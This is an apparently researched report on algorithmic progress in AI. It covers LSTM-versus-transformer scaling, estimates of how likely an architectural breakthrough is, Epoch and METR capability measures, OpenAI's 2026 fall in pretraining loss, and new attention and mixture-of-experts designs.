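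A 7.9-fold gain leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text and, for each design, fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. The loss above an irreducible 1.9 fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, C^(−0.089) for the 2017-style transformer and C^(−0.093) for the modern one.

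These small differences compound as compute grows. By the formula in the previous section, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about seven. The same increase multiplies the modern transformer's gain over the 2017 transformer by only about 1.3, so the refinements made after 2017 barely changed how transformers scale.

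Another change whose benefit depends on scale was in how developers divided compute between model size and training text, not in architecture. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues used the two published formulas to calculate the benefit of this correction. The formulas give similar results at around 10²⁰ operations and then diverge. Above 10²³ operations, the benefit doubles with roughly every fourfold increase in compute.

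Extended to the compute of leading models in 2023, the results add up to a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla balance | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | about 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The last group includes mixture-of-experts. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and many small improvements could plausibly account for the difference, though the 22,000 figure may itself be wrong.

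### Why the answer depends on the reference model

The transformer accounts for about a fifth of the logarithmic gain in the regression and nearly three quarters in the experiments. Much of the difference comes from how each method treats a single invention whose value keeps growing.

As the previous section explained, ever larger transformers can seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM but not when compared with an ordinary transformer. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, shows how this distorts a regression on calendar time. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because models got bigger, the regression would show methods improving steadily by about 39 percent a year, even though no one had discovered anything since 2018.

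The LSTM is the right reference for measuring how much modern models have gained from everything invented since 2012. The size test for 2026 instead uses the best design already in use as its reference, because the test is meant to show whether researchers are still finding better methods. On that basis, progress looks much slower. According to the table, all the methods added to the transformer up to 2023 gave roughly a tenfold gain, and more than half of that, on a logarithmic scale, came from rebalancing model size and the amount of training text.

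### How much of the transformer's gain was due to compute

Judging from the ablation results, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6-fold on the smallest models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at the compute used for the leading models of 2017 and 352-fold at the compute used for those of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the smallest experiments showed about 30 percent of the 2023 gain, and about three quarters of it was available to the leading developers of 2017.

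These figures support crediting architecture, because no amount of tuning would have given the LSTM the same slope, and nothing else on the list had nearly as large an effect. They may understate architecture's contribution. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer made it convenient to use very large amounts of compute. If so, some of the benefit credited to scaling also depended on the new design.

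People who credit compute can cite the same numbers. With only its sixfold gain on small models, the transformer would have been one good idea among several, and the rest of the gain appeared only because someone paid for bigger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates the effect of scale from an earlier version of the experimental results, which gave a total gain of 21,400-fold by 2025. If training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

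The transformer's history shows that one new design can matter more than all the other changes of method in a decade, provided that compute keeps growing. This doesn't mean that architecture matters more than scaling in general. Measured efficiency can also rise a lot in a year without any new design, since developers were still benefiting from the transformer in 2023. Fast progress in 2026 therefore wouldn't be enough to show that an architectural breakthrough took place that year.

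### How far to trust the experiments

The largest model in the scaling runs had 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³, and calls the extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues tested its effect by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain, so the ranking of causes is more certain than the size of the total.

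The LSTM's exponent is also harder to check than the transformer's, because very little has been published on how LSTMs scale. For transformers, a separate replication of the Chinchilla work found exponents from 0.092 to 0.106, which fits the 0.093 found here. If someone found better training settings for large LSTMs, the gap would shrink. Gundlach and colleagues also cite two other studies. One, on speech models, found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, while the other found little difference after replacing part of a translation model with an LSTM.

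The experiments used a single-layer LSTM, which outperformed a two-layer version at every size tested. It is a reasonable stand-in for what researchers had before 2017, but not for recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernized LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a transformer for the same compute. The 352-fold gain is therefore relative to one old design, and part of it may reflect how little work had gone into scaling that design.

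The setup probably understates the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks, because the passages were only 128 tokens long and transformers tend to compare better on longer texts. The experiments also leave out most of what companies now work on, including changes to the training data and post-training, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The 72 percent is the transformer's share of only the pretraining efficiency gains that the study counted, so its share of all progress in AI must be smaller.

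### What newer studies add

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran the closest experiment to a follow-up. They took a published model recipe and a public training text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year for recipes.

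The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, both transformers, so the comparison covers a period when the basic architecture did not change. Six years of published refinements together barely exceeded the threefold gain that a single new design needs to pass the size test. However, refinements that help only with large models or long texts would hardly show up at this scale. Patel and Han think the main value of such work was to stop very large training runs from failing, which no measure of efficiency at a fixed scale can capture.

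Byrnes reaches a similar view from published evidence. Excluding the transformer, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost about a 600th as much to train. Byrnes roughly attributes the saving to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better data (8), better learning algorithms (5) and more efficient software (2.5). Byrnes acknowledges having no experience training language models, and other breakdowns would fit the same total.

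*Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares much larger models released in different periods from late 2022 onward, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. If a new design with a better exponent had spread through the industry, extra compute should have begun to raise scores by more than it did before. The estimated benefit of compute was higher in every later period, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The data are too noisy to rule out a moderate change, but they show no sign of an advance as large as the transformer.

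Forethought makes the most important correction to the count of past breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but two dedicated studies found that it grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but under either one, mixture-of-experts would have met a threshold of a threefold gain when leading developers first adopted it. It may therefore count as a second breakthrough.

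Estimates of the overall rate of progress still differ enormously, mainly because they cover different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Model recipes on small models, 2019–2025 | 1.24 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data together | 1.57 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods against an LSTM, to 2023 | about 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining methods and data, by regression | about 2.7 |
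| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training; a best guess | 10 (range 2 to 50) |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, based on how quickly the compute needed to reach an already attained level of ability falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the price of running models of a given quality, adjusted for cheaper hardware, has fallen 3.22-fold a year, close to the regression's figure for training. However, Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation has little to do with how efficiently anyone trains the largest models, so the match supports the regression's figure less than it seems to.

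The higher estimates of progress include more data work and post-training, so they provide little information about architecture. The faster overall progress has been, the smaller the share of it that probably came from new designs.

### The chance of a breakthrough in a single year

The historical record provides a starting probability for an architectural breakthrough, as defined in the previous section. In the 14 calendar years from 2012 to 2025, a strict count finds one breakthrough, the transformer, and a looser count adds mixture-of-experts. The Chinchilla correction was large enough to qualify, but it changed how developers balance model size and the amount of training text, not the architecture.

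Dividing events by years is a crude way to estimate the yearly probability of a rare event, because a short record with no events gives an estimate of zero. A common fix is to add half an event and one year to the record, so k events in n years give a yearly probability of (k + ½)/(n + 1).

| Record | Events | Years | Simple rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only, 2012–2025 | 1 | 14 | 7% | 10% |
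| After the transformer, 2018–2025 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 6% |
| Transformer and mixture-of-experts, 2012–2025 | 2 | 14 | 14% | 17% |

The estimated rate depends on the period chosen. People study the years around 2017 because the transformer appeared then, so a record that includes those years may exaggerate the usual rate. The years since 2018 are a useful check. On the other hand, the record starts after LSTMs were invented, so it excludes their invention. It could also be missing an event from the later period, because companies have published less about their leading models in recent years.

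With only one event in 14 years, a standard 95 percent interval for the chance of such an event in a given year runs from 0.2 to 34 percent. Narrowing that range requires judging whether 2026 resembled the years before it. Developers had more compute and more help from AI in searching for new designs, which would raise the chance, but a new design also had to beat a transformer that thousands of people had spent years refining, which would lower it. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, so there is little reason to move far from the historical rate.

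A reasonable starting probability for a single year is therefore 5 to 20 percent, and the best single estimate is 10 percent. Manifold's traders gave 28 percent in May 2026, which is compatible with this range because their question also counted new combinations of known parts. The probability that a new architecture supplied most of a year's progress should be less than 10 percent, because the design would also have to arrive early in the year and contribute more than compute, data and post-training combined.

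## Measuring the progress of 2026 and explaining the fall in pretraining loss

By November 2026, the best public models had passed both of Ajeya Cotra's median forecasts for the end of the year, a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a METR time horizon of 24 hours. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling about seven times as fast as it had from 2022 through 2025. The index and the time horizon measure finished models, so they mix the effects of pretraining, post-training and tools. Pretraining loss measures the pretrained model alone, so it is the most useful of the three for separating causes.

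### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two. Early models fail nearly every question, later ones answer nearly all of them, and at either extreme the scores no longer separate good models from better ones. Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability A, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The model's expected score is then

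1/(1 + e^(−s(A − D))),

which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100 percent as ability rises. Epoch looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. To fix the units, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

The leading model at the end of 2025 was GPT-5.2 Pro, which Epoch AI gives a score of 155.1, with an interval of 153.0 to 157.2. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in the autumn. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The best score rose by about 19 points in 11 months, compared with an earlier trend of about 14 points a year. Most of the speedup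 came after March.

The index has no natural unit. The statistical model determines what a five-point gain means, so a faster rise could partly reflect which benchmarks Epoch includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's own index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while progress on advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If so, a company that trains mainly for coding would look better on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's.

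### METR's time horizon

The time horizon has a more intuitive unit, human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR built the original version from three sets of tasks. One contains 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, ran the models on them and fitted a curve to each model's success rate. In a simple form, the curve is

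P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time is a quarter of h. Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, fits that pattern. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives its horizon as 16 hours at 50 percent success, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives it as 4 hours at 80 percent.

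METR's original tasks became too easy during the year. In January, the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gave a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By April the leader was Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could show the model's upper limit.

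METR published an update on November 20 that adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On the tasks with checkable answers, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

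A horizon of 27 hours is slightly above Cotra's median of 24, but Cotra made the forecast when METR was still using the old tasks. The change of tasks also makes growth rates calculated from published figures unreliable. The rise from about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling every five months, noticeably slower than METR's own estimate of 3.6 months. METR's estimate is close to the pace before 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's previous update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, half the original estimate of 7 months. The time horizon therefore shows fast progress in 2026 but no clear acceleration.

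METR's original tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: software scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom tight and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin adds that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative sample. The new tasks that require judgment partly address the criticism that the originals differ from ordinary work, and models do worse on them. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

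### Whether real work improved as much

Ramez Naam uses evidence from inside AI companies to argue that the index and the time horizon greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. A common rule of thumb, that five points on Epoch's index double the 80 percent horizon, predicts tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had expected some gap, because its scale uses the times of skilled outsiders, and a specialist who knows the codebase can finish a job up to ten times faster. The gaps Naam finds are much larger than that tenfold difference.

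Naam also argues that AI's performance on real work is improving more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which allow a rough check of this claim. The last two rows of this table come from drawing the type of curve METR uses through each month's two success rates, with each rate placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range.

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
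|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Models were completing much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve far below the range of the data, but the October figure agrees with Naam's.

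The choice of tasks could partly explain both the rise and its limits. OpenAI warned that researchers had changed what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). If they handed over harder problems as the agents improved, the success rates would understate the progress. Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

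Naam's objection is strong as a claim about what models can do. A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a company can give a model three days of work and rely on the result. The objection is weaker as an argument that progress was slow, since OpenAI's own success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss from 2022 to 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants companies to use pretraining loss as a shared measure and to agree on limits tied to it. Companies rarely release these figures because competitors can use them to judge how good a model was before post-training.

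Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to the fourth. Repeating this for every token in a text and averaging gives

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, which is why pretraining loss also goes by the name log-perplexity. Reversing the sign gives e^(−L), the model's typical probability for the correct token.

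| Model | Pretraining loss | Typical probability for the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 47% |

The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company keeps it out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the loss series for METR, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart.

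Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from post-training, such as learning to reason through a problem step by step. It also doesn't show which skills will appear. Pachocki links losses below 0.8 to new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, but acknowledges that nobody knew in advance where those abilities would emerge. Raschka is still struck by how closely the loss has followed the models' perceived performance.

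Comparisons between companies are harder still, because developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Pachocki concedes this in a list of limitations that Mint's *Explained* reprints, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection. It also applies to the curve that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published for the company's models in December 2026. A lower number at one company wouldn't show that its model was better, so the most useful comparison is between models from the same company.

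### What the fall is worth in effective compute

A drop of 0.11 in loss sounds small. Converting it to effective compute shows how much larger an old-style training run would have to be to achieve the same improvement. The scaling formula from the second section, L = E + aC^(−α), gives the ratio between the new and the old effective compute as

((L_old − E)/(L_new − E))^(1/α).

A fall in pretraining loss from 0.871 to 0.761, close to the size of the drop during 2026, would have taken five years at the pace before February and takes about eight and a half months at the pace since then. If the irreducible loss E is 0.5, the loss above that floor falls from 0.371 to 0.261, a ratio of 1.42. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 1.42¹⁰, or about 34, if the exponent α is 0.10, and by a factor of about 10 if α is 0.15.

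Both parameters are illustrative. OpenAI has published neither, and Pachocki says nobody knows the floor for this text. An exponent near 0.10 fits the earlier experiments on ordinary text, but the exponent for company code could be different. Changing either parameter changes the answer a great deal.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Gain if the exponent is 0.10 | Gain if the exponent is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
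| 0.3 | 8.5 times | 4.2 times |
| 0.5 | 34 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 183 times | 32 times |

Normal growth in training compute isn't enough to explain the fall in loss in any of these cases. Compute grows only 2.7-fold in eight and a half months at the rate cited earlier for notable models, 4.1 times a year. OpenAI must have enlarged its runs unusually quickly, found better methods or data, or measured something other than general progress.

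### Whether the bend is a measurement artefact

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), who reports Ord's concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is possible but unlikely. Such an artefact could arise in several ways.

A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is the best-known risk. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and OpenAI moved to a larger one, o200k, with GPT-4o in 2024. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for such changes. A larger tokenizer usually cuts text into fewer tokens, so each one carries more information and is harder to predict. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 900. The average loss is 0.90 if the file is split into 1,000 tokens and 0.947 if it is split into 950, although the model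 predicts the file equally well. At the early rate of 0.022 a year, that difference would offset about two years of progress.

However, this error wouldn't explain the bend. It would make models from 2024 onward look worse than they were, so the flat stretch would look too flat, but it wouldn't lower the loss in 2026. For that, OpenAI would have had to change tokenizers again, to one that cuts text into smaller pieces. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the error.

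OpenAI also admits that its set of held-out text is small. A small sample makes each score less precise, but every model is scored on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard file affects them all similarly. Chance could shift the date of the bend or change its sharpness, but it is unlikely to produce a sustained fall across successive models.

Leaks of test data into training are harder to rule out. OpenAI deliberately excluded the internal code from training in the GPT-4.5 period, according to a write-up by the software company Weights & Biases. Exact copies are therefore unlikely, but indirect overlap is still possible. If the held-out files include code that OpenAI's models helped write, newer models trained on similar output would predict those files more easily.

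The unknown floor has the opposite effect. As a model's loss approaches it, the same proportional increase in compute lowers the loss by less and less, so steady progress should flatten the curve. OpenAI's curve got steeper instead. Artefacts may have exaggerated the change in slope, mainly by hiding earlier progress, but no known artefact explains the drop in 2026.

### Larger runs, stored research and better data

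The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027* paraphrases a footnote in which OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. OpenAI didn't say how much of the gain came from research and how much from compute. The most useful missing evidence is the same chart plotted against training compute, which Raschka asks for. If every model lay on one smooth curve, larger runs would be enough to explain the gain. If the 2026 models lay well below the curve of the earlier ones, better methods or data would have to account for the difference.

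The most specific account comes from gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was recovering from two years of failing to scale up pretraining. gw describes this failure as common knowledge. According to gw, OpenAI fixed the problem with a model code-named Spud around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had more computing power than its recent pretraining runs had used, so it could make several larger runs in quick succession.

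The timing is plausible, since gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and the pretraining run behind GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis that others have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

The required increase in compute is plausible too. If OpenAI missed two years of growth at 4.1 times a year, catching up would give a 17-fold increase. Multiplying this by the 2.7-fold growth expected during 2026 gives about 45-fold, more than the 10- to 34-fold increase needed if the irreducible loss is 0.5, so OpenAI would not have had to catch up completely. However, if the irreducible loss is 0.6 and the exponent is 0.10, the fall would require 183 times as much compute, and larger runs alone could not explain it.

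GPT-4.5 is further evidence that scale was enough to produce part of the fall in pretraining loss. Mowshowitz notes that it was larger than other models of its time and scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI had therefore already achieved part of the 2026 improvement in early 2025 by making a bigger model. Its next models were worse at predicting text, probably because they were smaller and cheaper to run.

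Stored research probably contributed less than compute, but the estimate depends on which rate of progress is right. In Patel and Han's experiments on small models, recipes and data together improved 1.57-fold a year, so a two-year backlog would give a gain of about 2.5 times. The regression by Ho and colleagues gives 2.7-fold a year, or about 7 times over two years. Either would add substantially to the gains from larger runs. Some methods also help more at larger scale, so ideas that looked minor in small tests could have become valuable when OpenAI applied them to a very large model.

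OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's September release to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This is marketing copy, but it agrees with Brockman's remark and the footnote. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, and that AI helped develop ideas only for GPT-6.2.

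Faster discovery could explain the bend instead of a backlog. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speedup in seven public records of algorithmic efficiency, including the time needed to train a small language model called nanoGPT. As of August it had found no clear acceleration, even in the two records to which AI had contributed. Discovery could still have sped up inside companies that keep their methods secret. But a backlog explains the bend without any speedup, because ideas found at a steady rate can all take effect in one model.

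Better data could lower the loss by making the model better at prediction in general or by making the training text more like the test text. The second matters here because OpenAI tests only on code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mixture as one of the dull choices that still bring gains, and a company that raised that share would probably get a lower loss on its codebase even if its models became no better at anything else. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would show which had happened.

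Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*, argues that data drives most progress. Open models trail closed ones by only about four months, which he thinks would be hard to explain if secret training tricks were the main advantage. Rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't copy its architecture or settings that way. The argument supports data as a cause of progress across the industry. It explains a sudden bend at one company less well, unless OpenAI also changed its data sharply in early 2026, which nothing published shows.

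If recovery is the main explanation, other companies' loss curves shouldn't bend at the same time as OpenAI's. Evidence from Google supports this prediction. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's researchers credited better pretraining for part of the improvement in Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. But such statements are only weak evidence about loss, because a company can use better pretraining to make a model cheaper to run at the same loss. OpenAI also claimed pretraining improvements for GPT-5.2 the following month, and its loss series shows little difference between that model and GPT-4.

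The best available explanation is that OpenAI recovered by resuming scaling and applying research it had already accumulated. Better data probably helped, by an unknown amount. If this is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and its spare compute. At the rate since February, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2. The internal model on OpenAI's chart has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the slowdown had not started by November. If the steep fall continues through 2027, a one-time recovery will no longer be enough to explain it.

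### What improved while the loss was flat

OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 even though their pretraining loss hardly changed. Lee puts the time horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours, roughly 90 times GPT-4's horizon. METR's early trend implies a fall in loss of only about 0.06 over the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the loss has a floor of 0.5, that corresponds to a three- to fivefold increase in effective compute. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

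The timing of broader gains supports this view. Epoch AI compared four measures of ability and found that progress on three of them accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. Companies were then using more reinforcement learning, giving models more compute when they answered and training them to write out their reasoning, and Epoch can't fully separate the effects of these changes. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions, which would make sense if post-training mainly improves the skills that companies train for.

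Pretraining may have improved even though loss stayed flat. If the newer models were smaller, as their lower running costs suggest, matching GPT-4's loss took better methods or data. The change of tokenizer may also have hidden some progress. Lower running costs made reinforcement learning more affordable, because it requires a model to generate and check huge numbers of attempts. Tools and other supporting software contributed too, and Marcus attributes much of the advance in early 2026 to additions such as code interpreters and automatic checking.

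Pretraining and post-training also depend on each other. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 was the first model good enough at prediction to use step-by-step reasoning productively, which motivated OpenAI to train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes finds the right answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Reasoning models may therefore have required both GPT-4's pretraining and the later post-training, even though nearly all the improvement after 2023 came from post-training.

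Pretraining and post-training both improved in 2026, which makes their shares of the progress harder to separate. OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose by about 19 points between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier trend, from a period when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat, would have produced about 13. If post-training and tools kept adding points at the old rate, pretraining accounted for the other 6, or about a third of the year's gain. This estimate is crude because the earlier trend includes other companies' models, some of which probably benefited from better pretraining, and because gains from post-training may have sped up or slowed down in 2026. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so companies could at first increase it much faster than their total compute, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large share.

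## Checking whether a new architecture reached the leading models

None of the main designs published in 2026 passes all three tests for an architectural breakthrough. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are still transformers or hybrids of parts that language models already used. Most of the year's changes reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts and do little to make models more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose far less about their designs, so one of them could have made a larger change without revealing it. Such a change could even explain the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

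### What to look for in a technical report

Open-weight models are the place to start because their technical reports and configuration files show how the layers work. Comparing a model's report with the previous generation's gives a list of changes, some of which have nothing to do with architecture. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes new attention layers, new connections between layers, a new optimizer and better training text. Only the first two are architectural changes, and the model is still a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, like DeepSeek-V3.

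The next thing to look for is an ablation of each change. Developers usually run ablations on small models, since few would pay for a second full-size training run to isolate one part. Without an ablation, the total gain over the previous model is still an upper limit on the architecture's contribution, provided none of the other changes made the model worse.

The new connections in DeepSeek-V4 are typical of the year's smaller changes. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four such lists per token and learns how to mix them. An earlier version, from 2025, often made training unstable, so DeepSeek requires the numbers in the mixing matrix to be nonnegative and each row and column to add up to one. This keeps signals from growing as they pass through many layers.

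### More experts, with few of them active

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer combines their outputs. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, each layer runs 6 of its 384 experts, plus one that every token uses. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for each token.

Training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of six operations per active weight per token. A model of the same size that used all its weights on every token would have needed 33 times as many. Using only some of the experts for each token saves compute but not memory, because the hardware still has to hold all of them.

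Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has also been adding experts. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) describes a finding from Kimi K2, the company's 2025 model, that adding experts while holding compute fixed consistently lowers the loss. Kimi K2 ran 8 of 384 experts, or 2.1 percent, and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, runs 16 of 896, or 1.8 percent. The active share hardly changed, and *Kimi K2* (2025) already described the model's design as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Mixture-of-experts in 2026 therefore counts as a refinement of a part that leading models already had.

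### What long texts cost

Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons. A text of 10,000 tokens takes 50 million comparisons. A text 100 times as long, at one million tokens, takes 500 billion, which is 10,000 times as many. These counts are for a single set of queries in one layer, and a large model has thousands of such sets.

The new attention layers reduce the number of items each token attends to. The figures below use DeepSeek-V4-Pro's settings for the two compressed designs.

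| Type of layer | Items read per new token after 10,000 tokens | After 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed sparse attention | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Heavily compressed attention | 206 | 7,940 |
| Linear attention | One memory of fixed size | The same |

A compressed sparse attention layer first merges the stored keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, using a learned weighted average. A small scoring network called an indexer then rates all the entries against the current token, and the layer attends only to the 1,024 highest-rated. It also attends to the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text usually matters most. A heavily compressed attention layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. DeepSeek-V4 alternates the two types of layer.

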